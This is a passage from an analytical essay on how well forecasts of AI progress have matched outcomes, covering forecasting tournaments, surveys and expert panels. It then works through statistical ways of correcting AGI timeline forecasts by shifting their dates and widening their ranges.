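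All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The authors also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

This was a large revision for Lifland, despite his wide range. His August percentiles imply roughly a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone, so he presumably gave it no higher a chance. At 20%, the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, which is also the total movement expected by the end of 2027. Moving to just over 50% is a movement of about 0.3², or 0.09, so this one revision made up more than half of the expected total. If he had started at 10%, the revision would have exceeded the expected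 total. Lifland's range allowed for late arrivals but may have given too little probability to early ones.

The 4% event is stronger evidence of overprecision than a shift in a median, because the model assigned it a probability in advance. But it isn't certain that the event happened. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure were 1.3 and the same share were due to AI, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2. The 4% also came from the model, and the forecasters adjust its results before publishing their own forecasts.

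Forecasters may instead be overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Many people with later timelines accept that such automation may come soon, but doubt that it will quickly lead to AI that beats top experts at everything, for example because data from other fields will be hard to collect. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

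Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that several other forecasters moved their dates after the same report. One mistaken estimate could have misled them all, so their revisions are not independent confirmation. Later revisions may help to distinguish overreaction from ranges that were too narrow. Forecasters who overreact should tend to move back, as Kokotajlo did when his median went from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then to an earlier date. Forecasters whose ranges were too narrow should be as likely to move further in the same direction as to reverse.

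## How have AI forecasts done where the answer is known?

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI yet, but many dated predictions about AI test scores, company revenue and mathematical proofs can now be checked. Most were made one to three years ahead. They show which way people erred, and one survey also shows how often individual ranges contained the answer.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments. The tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers when the organizers published their scoring in September 2025. The table, drawn from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the chances that participants gave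 to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

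If each figure is the chance of a result at least that good, results with a figure below 10% fall above an 80% range. On that assumption, the experts' ranges contained three of the four results and the superforecasters' contained one.

How surprising this is depends on how closely the four results are connected. A calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. With four independent questions, her average would be 9.7% or lower about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or lower about one time in 25. But the same language models produced much of the progress on all four. If the four results amounted to a single event, it was one to which the superforecasters had given a one-in-ten chance. The truth is between these two cases. The institute may also have highlighted these four results because they were surprising.

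The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may therefore owe more to optimism about technology than to good calibration.

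Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of many participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

Forecasters had made similar errors in an earlier project. In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores. He recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the first year's results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. In the second year, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

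### A survey that asked for ranges

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast what AI would do in 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group, analyzed the results with the organizers. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. They expected fast progress, and half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030.

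Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and 111 to 149 people gave a valid one on each question. The last column of the table shows how many of these ranges contained the outcome.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
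| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the correct answer, close to the stated 80%. In earlier experiments, professionals' ranges were typically right only 40 to 60% of the time. The 77% result is the best available evidence that people can give good ranges about AI, at least for a year ahead.

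The 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, so the evidence is weaker than the number of ranges suggests. Treating each question as one observation gives an average hit rate of 77%, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 67 to 87%. This is compatible with good calibration and hard to reconcile with a hit rate of 50%, but the seven outcomes were not fully independent. Only a little over a third of the people who answered each question gave a range, and they may have been more careful than those who didn't. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the hit rate for that question may refer to the lower figure.

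The form of the questions must have helped too. Respondents saw the latest score and knew that most benchmarks can't exceed 100%, so a range of 60 to 95% covers a large part of what is possible. Revenue has no ceiling, and its hit rate was the lowest of the seven. Language models also did worst on large quantities.

The revenue forecasts also started from an old number. The $4.7 billion on the form included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the later figure would have given about $22 billion, closing roughly 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew by a factor of nearly five in a year, which almost nobody expected.

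The combined median forecast of 40% looks almost perfect partly because two larger errors offset each other. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high in 2025, which it did. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise its rating for cybersecurity and a 65% chance that it would raise its rating for AI acting on its own, and it raised both.

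### The expert panel so far

LEAP, the panel whose AGI forecasts appear above, also makes forecasts for the next year or two, and several of these proved too low almost immediately. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

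That score is less precise than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and that earlier models had collectively already solved three of them. The median forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so it was clearly too low, but only by about three problems.

In spring 2026, LEAP survey respondents forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public 3. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, while the survey was still open. Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panelist,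 says the record reached three hours in April, eight months before the end of the forecast period.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. They correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment.

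Todd's own record has three outcomes inside his ranges and two outside:

| Question | Todd's median | Outcome by October 2026 | Inside his range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | No, too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | No, too slow |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours (range about 5–9) | On track | Yes, so far |
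| Work tasks that AI assists with | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Yes |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Probably lower | Yes, so far |

Five outcomes are too few to show whether his ranges were too narrow. If his 80% ranges were perfectly calibrated, three or fewer of five outcomes would fall inside them about a quarter of the time, and for 50% ranges three would be slightly better than expected. The size of the two misses is more informative. The 94% score on FrontierMath nearly matched the 97% he had forecast for 2030, and he was already more optimistic than most of the panel.

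Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts of progress were too slow. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, so he often chose a number halfway between. The halfway point is a reasonable median, but the range around it has to include both trends, and his apparently didn't. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points, but a score that has doubled from 2% to 4% may keep doubling.

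Who makes a forecast seems to matter as much as how they make it. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% within a year. In 2025, most LEAP panelists gave figures below Todd's 32% for the end of 2026. The AI Digest respondents had less standing, but they had followed the field closely and believed in rapid progress, and in this case they were right.

### The mathematics forecast

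In its surveys, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve long-standing unsolved mathematics problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and people had solved only one. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 27 years away, or about 2050, as VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported. In December 2024, little more than a year after that survey, 1,580 researchers took part in the next one, and the median moved four years later, to about 2054.

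AI solved one of the problems 21 months after that survey. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an unreleased model's proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Ten weeks later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

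OpenAI's staff set the model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on September 1, but they "didn't expect it to solve any", the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Up to 10,000 copies of the model worked for about 88 hours. If people with full access to the system couldn't foresee the result a week ahead, outsiders could hardly have predicted its date precisely, but they could have given more probability to an early date.

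A median doesn't show how many researchers' ranges included 2026, but it allows some estimates of how wide those ranges would have had to be. In the 2023 survey, the typical respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within a quarter of the median wait. If researchers spread their mathematics dates in the same proportion, a typical 80% range around 2054 began in about 2032, six years after the event. A range that started in September 2026 and was balanced around the median on a logarithmic scale would have had to extend past the year 2500.

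A forecaster with no idea when the breakthrough would come might have given it the same chance every year. The table applies that assumption to the published forecasts. The LEAP experts answered in August and September 2025. Their question was easier to satisfy because it also counted AI that "substantially assisted" in a solution.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Implied chance by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
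| AI researchers, median, December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 4% |
| LEAP experts, bottom quartile | 30% by 2040 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, median | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
| LEAP experts, top quartile | 81% by 2040 | 10% |

The panel's median comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and its quartiles come from a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Anyone who expected AI to improve gradually would have put less of the probability in the first years, so most forecasters' actual probabilities were probably lower than those in the table. Even the most optimistic quarter of the panel apparently started at around 10%. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

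*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) collected forecasts from 17 people on the prediction site Metaculus of when an AI working independently would solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median was December 2035, much earlier than the researchers', and they gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030 and a 7.3% chance to a date after 2070. Their condition is stricter than the survey's because it requires journal publication, but their distribution allowed for what happened in 2026, while the researchers' typical range almost certainly didn't.

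Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting the progress in mathematics in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". One correct prediction among so many public ones is weak evidence of skill, and the same is true of the famous forecasts of earlier decades.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the Navier–Stokes result was controversial. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with AI tools, including OpenAI's, and Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data had helped improve its models. The dispute over credit makes little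 difference to the forecast, because AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis and, by Todd's account, had solved hundreds of other significant open problems by October.

The miss was therefore mostly due to bias. The researchers' central date was almost three decades too late, and no ordinary widening would have made their range include 2026. The range began in 2032. Widening it on a logarithmic scale by the factor of 1.9 from the earlier example would have moved its start to about early 2027, still slightly too late, and made its end centuries later.

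### Forecasts that were too fast

Several forecasts overestimated progress, though usually by less than others underestimated it. The AI Digest respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model reached 80.9%. Some had reasoned that companies were working hard to raise that score, which was true, and that scores usually climb quickly to their ceiling. Epoch AI's analyst had expected FrontierMath to pass 50% easily by the end of 2025 and considered 75% reasonable. The score was 40.7% then and 94% nine months later, so the expected rise came later than forecast.

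Respondents also expected public concern about technology to rise to more than three times the level it actually reached. A few predicted above 5%, mostly because they thought voters would become alarmed about job losses and safety. Forecasting how people will react to AI is evidently a different skill from forecasting the technology. People who work on a technology may assume that everyone else will soon care about it as much as they do.

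AI company leaders also predicted advances too early, though Todd thinks only by a little. He suggests that a reader would have done well to expect whatever they predicted for the next six months to happen within six to 18 months. Some of their larger predictions are still unresolved, including the dates between 2026 and 2029 that leaders of the main companies gave for human-level AI.

The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in some respects and slower progress in others. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed it described. But it forecast annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated in November was also five months ahead of the scenario.

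### Bias, width and what the scores leave out

Most errors in forecasts of what AI systems could do were underestimates. All four of the tournament's AI results were better than participants expected, and so were the LEAP results on programming, mathematics and long software tasks. Predicting faster progress would have improved nearly all of these forecasts, which suggests bias, but the evidence is limited because the questions overlap heavily. The same few companies built the models, and a single acceleration after 2024 raised most of the scores, so a dozen misses may amount to only two or three independent ones. Wind and solar forecasts from the 2010s are hard to interpret for the same reason.

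Shifting all the forecasts toward faster change would have worsened those for hydrogen costs, carbon capture and public concern, and made the correct forecasts for economic growth and employment too high. The record supports a correction for test scores and perhaps revenue. It provides much less evidence about adoption, or about the costs and physical tasks that also matter for HLMI.

There is less evidence about the width of forecasters' ranges, because most published results are medians. The AI Digest hit rates are the main exception, and they don't show that ranges were too narrow in general. FrontierMath is the clearest case because the median forecast was almost exactly right. Any misses there must come from people whose estimates were too high or too low and whose ranges didn't allow for the error. The hit rate was 76.5%, close to the stated confidence level. On revenue, the median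 forecast was about half the true figure, so bias alone could explain the low hit rate.

The LEAP white paper attributes about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between them. If that split applies to the variance, a typical panelist's distribution has a standard deviation about 70% as large as that of the panel's combined distribution. An expert who saw how much her colleagues disagreed, and had no special reason to trust herself over them, would widen her own range by a factor of about 1.4. This is an indirect sign of overprecision that doesn't depend on any outcome, though it can't be used to detect errors that the whole panel shares.

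Benchmarks are also an imperfect measure of broader ability. The tasks in RE-Bench have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike most research, and Epoch AI warns that a high score doesn't mean AI can automate AI research. A forecast range of a few points can also miss for reasons unrelated to AI progress, because some benchmarks change after the forecast is made and different testers report different scores. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of its tasks depend on live websites. OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of about 25% for o3, but the highest score in Epoch AI's own tests was closer to 19%.

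People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI's example is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects it much later than Lifland does, largely because he thinks benchmark scores are weaker evidence of progress toward human-level AI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the research benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later, with a small difference in favor of the later group. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. A forecaster's record on next year's benchmark scores is therefore a poor basis for choosing between HLMI forecasts of 2030 and 2060.

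## How should an AI timeline be corrected?

The LEAP panel's AGI forecast from spring 2026 is a good one to correct because it is recent and gives several points on the distribution. Its median answers work out to a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. For this forecast, a majority vote of the panel decides whether AGI exists.

These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall chances for 2050 are 25%, 16% and 90%, with a median of 25%. Multiplying the two medians gives 40% instead. Calculating the exact figures would require each panelist's own answers.

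### Widening the panel's forecast

Counted from 2026, the four dates are 13, 24, 39 and 74 years away. The logarithms of these waits fit a bell curve well, with a median wait of about 31 years and a standard deviation of 1.03. In years, this means that about two-thirds of the probability lies between 11 and 86 years away. The curve matches all four of the panel's figures to within a percentage point. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then:

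Φ((ln *t* − ln 31) / (1.03 × widening factor))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. For 2030, *t* is 4, which is about two standard deviations below the median, so the chance is 2%. Widening by 1.9, the factor for 80% ranges that contain the truth only half the time, puts 2030 about one standard deviation below the median, and the chance rises to 15%. A factor of 1.3 suits ranges with a hit rate of 68%.

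| Widening factor | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 22% | 40% | 80% | 2034–2141 |
| 1.3 | 6% | 28% | 43% | 74% | 2032–2197 |
| 1.9 | 15% | 34% | 45% | 67% | 2028–2401 |

The median stays at about 2057 in every row, and the chance of AGI by 2050 hardly changes, so someone planning for the middle of the century can mostly ignore the widening factor. It matters for someone planning for 2030, because the larger factor raises the estimated chance of AGI by then about sixfold.

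The figures for 2030 are also the least certain, because the panel's earliest published point is 2039 and the 2% comes from the shape of the fitted curve. A curve with a fatter early tail would give a higher starting probability and need less widening.

The fit also treats the 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 as a chance of later arrival, but some of it may mean "never". If half of it does, the calculation should leave out that 10% when widening the range, then add it back. The chance of AGI by 2030 then rises from about 1% to 12%, and the chance by 2100 falls from 80% to 66%. The assumption about "never" therefore matters less than the choice between 1.3 and 1.9.

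### Should the date move as well?

Most forecasts of what AI systems could do in 2025 and 2026 underestimated their progress, which suggests that the panel's median may be too late. The natural way to shift the forecast is to shorten every wait by the same proportion. The table shows the effect of cutting every wait by a third, which moves the median from 2057 to about 2047.

| Correction | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
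|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 22% | 40% | 80% |
| Waits a third shorter | 6% | 35% | 56% | 89% |
| A third shorter, widened by 1.3 | 11% | 39% | 55% | 83% |
| A third shorter, widened by 1.9 | 20% | 42% | 53% | 74% |

Shifting a forecast earlier and widening its range both raise the chance of AGI by 2030. An earlier median also raises the chance of AGI by 2100, but a wider range lowers it. A government preparing for an early arrival therefore has reason to raise its estimate of the 2030 chance whether the panel's median was too late or its range too narrow. Anyone planning for the end of the century, such as a pension fund, needs to know which error the panel made.

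It is harder to say how large a shift the record supports. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to 75%. At 65%, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three. They didn't assume the pace would stay constant, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and AI's own contribution to research to speed progress up somewhat.

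A pace taken from a single question can be very misleading. LEAP's median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR added a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Progress on this question was more than ten times as fast as forecast, but one model's result on one benchmark doesn't justify dividing the expected time until AGI by ten.

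Suppose a forecaster averages over many benchmark questions and decides that the predicted waits should have been half as long. She then has to judge how much of that error applies to AGI. If she applies half of it on the logarithmic scale, she multiplies the predicted waits for AGI by the square root of one half, or about 0.71. If she applies a third, she multiplies them by about 0.79, a cut of about a fifth.

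There are good reasons not to apply the whole benchmark error to the timeline. The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with answers that a computer can check, while the panel's milestone requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Todd also found that forecasts of AI's effects on economic growth and employment were about right, so forecasters have not underestimated everything about AI.

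The panel had also seen many of the misses by spring 2026 and may already have allowed for them. If so, correcting its forecast for the same misses would count them twice. But its next short-term forecast was again too low, so it had probably corrected too little.

The panel's other answers in the same survey also suggest that its AGI dates are too late. Experts rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would reach one of the top two levels, comparable to agriculture or the rise of humans. The fitted curve gives AGI only a 22% chance by 2040. Some people may expect AI to become as important as agriculture without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI. The 35% is also an average, which a few enthusiasts can raise, while the 22% comes from medians. Even so, it is odd to expect AI to have so large an effect before it can do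 most office work.

This evidence supports a cut of about a fifth better than one of a third, though the choice is a matter of judgment. The evidence leaves out what happened after the panel answered, including AI's success with famous unsolved mathematics problems and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Moving the date for those reasons is ordinary updating on news, and it is no longer needed once the panel has answered again with the same news in mind.

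### Adding the uncertainty that summaries leave out

The widening factor comes from other people's errors on other questions. Another approach is to list the sources of uncertainty that the panel's summary leaves out and, if they are independent, add their variances rather than their standard deviations. The table shows this calculation on the logarithmic scale, using figures from LEAP and the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

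| Source of uncertainty | Basis for the estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A typical expert's own uncertainty | The fitted curve (1.03²) | 1.05 |
| Disagreement between experts | LEAP's finding that it is about as large as experts' own uncertainty | 1.05 |
| Wording | Median waits for HLMI of 20 and 40 years | 0.12 |
| Definition | Pooled median waits of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL | 0.46 |
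| Total | | 2.7 |

For wording and for definition, the calculation treats the two answers as equally likely to be right. On a log scale, each answer then lies half the gap between the two from their midpoint, so the variance for wording is (½ × ln 2)², or 0.12.

The new standard deviation is the square root of the total variance, 1.64, which is about 1.6 times the original. With the median unchanged, this gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 70% chance by 2100. Disagreement between experts accounts for most of the increase. Wording can double the median wait, but it contributes very little because its variance is small relative to the total.

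Whether to include uncertainty about the definition depends on the decision. Someone betting on the panel's vote knows which definition applies and can leave most of that uncertainty out, which lowers the factor to about 1.45. A labor ministry that wants to know when machines will be able to replace most workers should include it, because no survey question matches its concern exactly. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI able to replace human labor fully or something comparably profound.

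The main danger in adding variances is counting the same uncertainty twice. A factor based on hit rates already covers every reason ranges miss, including the mistaken theories and vague questions behind much of the disagreement. Widening the range by a factor of 1.9 and then adding the three other variances gives an 80% range from about 18 months to more than 600 years after 2026, which is too wide to be useful.

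The correction also depends on how the forecasts were pooled. A survey curve that averages everyone's probabilities, such as the published one for HLMI, already includes the disagreement between respondents, while LEAP's median answers mostly leave it out. Adamczewski points out that answers in the researcher survey vary widely partly because the wording of the question affects them so much, so some of the apparent disagreement may disappear if everyone gets the same question.

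The sum of variances can't include errors that all the experts share. Allowing for those is a reason to use a factor somewhat above 1.45 even for LEAP's own definition. On the other side, people who gave ranges for AI questions a year ahead were nearly calibrated, which is a reason to doubt that 1.9 is right for this kind of forecaster. A factor of 1.5 is a sensible compromise. Combined with waits a fifth shorter, it gives these chances:

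| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's forecast | 2% | 22% | 40% | 80% |
| Waits a fifth shorter, widened by 1.5 | 12% | 36% | 49% | 76% |

The corrected median is about 2051, with an 80% range from 2029 to 2203. The range extends so late mainly because the panel itself gave a one-in-five chance that AGI won't arrive this century.

### The case for a narrower, earlier forecast

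Some forecasters think current trends are now clear enough to justify much narrower ranges than this. The AI Futures Project has made the most developed case for this view. In its August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues predicted when AI could fully automate coding by extrapolating how much it speeds up software engineers. They assume that the gain, meaning the speed-up factor minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current factor of 2, a doubling time of five months and a factor of 20 at full automation. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

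This method is attractive because large errors in the starting point barely change the forecast. An earlier METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 cuts the current gain to a fifth but moves the forecast date for full automation only about a year later. Lifland and colleagues also found that extrapolating from METR's task lengths and from company revenue gave similar dates, which they considered somewhat encouraging.

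The range is narrow because it relies on regular doubling, and that reliance is also its main weakness. If the doubling time lengthened to ten months, the wait would double to three and a half years. All three methods assume that a recent trend continues, so their agreement is weak evidence that it will. They also concern coding, for which there is far more data than for law, management or medicine, so a narrow range can be reasonable for automated coding even if it isn't for AGI.

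The project's revisions support an earlier date more than a narrower range. In August, the group reported feeling somewhat more confident, and Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. A forecaster can rationally change her mind that quickly after striking news, but a group that has just done so has little reason to narrow its ranges.

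### The case that institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but the drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also consider transformative.

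This argument is strong, but it mostly applies to forecasts of adoption. LEAP's milestone requires a system to be on sale and able to do the work at an acceptable cost, but sets no minimum for how many employers use it. HLMI and FAOL explicitly exclude adoption. Slow institutions are therefore a poor reason to move any of these dates later, except where developers need access to hospitals, courts or factories to train and test their systems.

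For forecasts of AI's economic effects, institutions may matter more than the date of AGI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about these effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress. If AGI arrives around 2050 and businesses then take five to thirty years to reorganize around it, correcting the AGI date by three years does little to improve a forecast of wages. The wage forecast needs its own range for that delay, which shouldn't be added to the AGI date because that date is only about when AGI arrives.

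### What surveys should ask and publish

Much of the guesswork in these corrections comes from missing data. Survey organizers should publish each respondent's anonymized answers, so that analysts can multiply each expert's probabilities before taking a median and can measure disagreement directly. Adamczewski's code and data for the 2023 researcher survey are already public. He also recommends that summaries give at least two points on the distribution and show the middle half of responses. For the combined HLMI and FAOL forecast, he suggests saying that full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103, which a journalist can print as easily as a single median date.

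Surveys about arrival dates should ask for the 10th and 90th percentiles as well as the quartiles. They should also ask for the chance that the milestone arrives by each of a few fixed years, and the chance that it never arrives. A direct answer for 2030 would have been much better than one extrapolated from a curve that starts in 2039.

Asking both for the probability by a given year and for the year at a given probability shows how stable forecasters' answers are. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent who was given the year 2043 saw a 50% chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by then. Among respondents asked when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Surveys could ask each person one version of the question, ask the other a few weeks later, and then have them reconcile their answers. They should also use the same time spans for every milestone. The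 2023 survey asked about 10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence but 10, 20 and 50 for full automation of labor, so analysts can't compare all the raw answers directly.

Every survey that asks about distant dates should also ask for 80% ranges on questions that will soon have answers. Twenty independent questions would usually be enough to distinguish good calibration from typical overprecision. A calibrated forecaster's ranges would contain 12 or fewer of the answers about 3% of the time, while the ranges of someone with a true hit rate of 50% would do so about 87% of the time. To be even roughly independent, the questions have to cover more than benchmarks, such as revenue, robot sales, hospital use and whether reviewers accept a paper written by an AI agent. LEAP already asks some questions of this kind. In spring 2026, its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour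 software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, while superforecasters expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037.

Asking the same people again is the only way to tell whether individuals revise their forecasts too much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this could also help separate real updating from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. LEAP has begun to do this. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice answered its question about AI's importance in 2040. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

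Some individual forecasts changed much more than those small averages. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so the average squared revision was at least 0.26. The experts' combined distribution has a variance of roughly 1.3. By Augenblick and Rabin's rule, the first nine months of a fifteen-year forecast therefore produced about a fifth of the movement panelists should expect by 2040. Some of this may be carelessness, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Asking a random group to answer again after a week, when little has happened, would show how much of the movement is carelessness.

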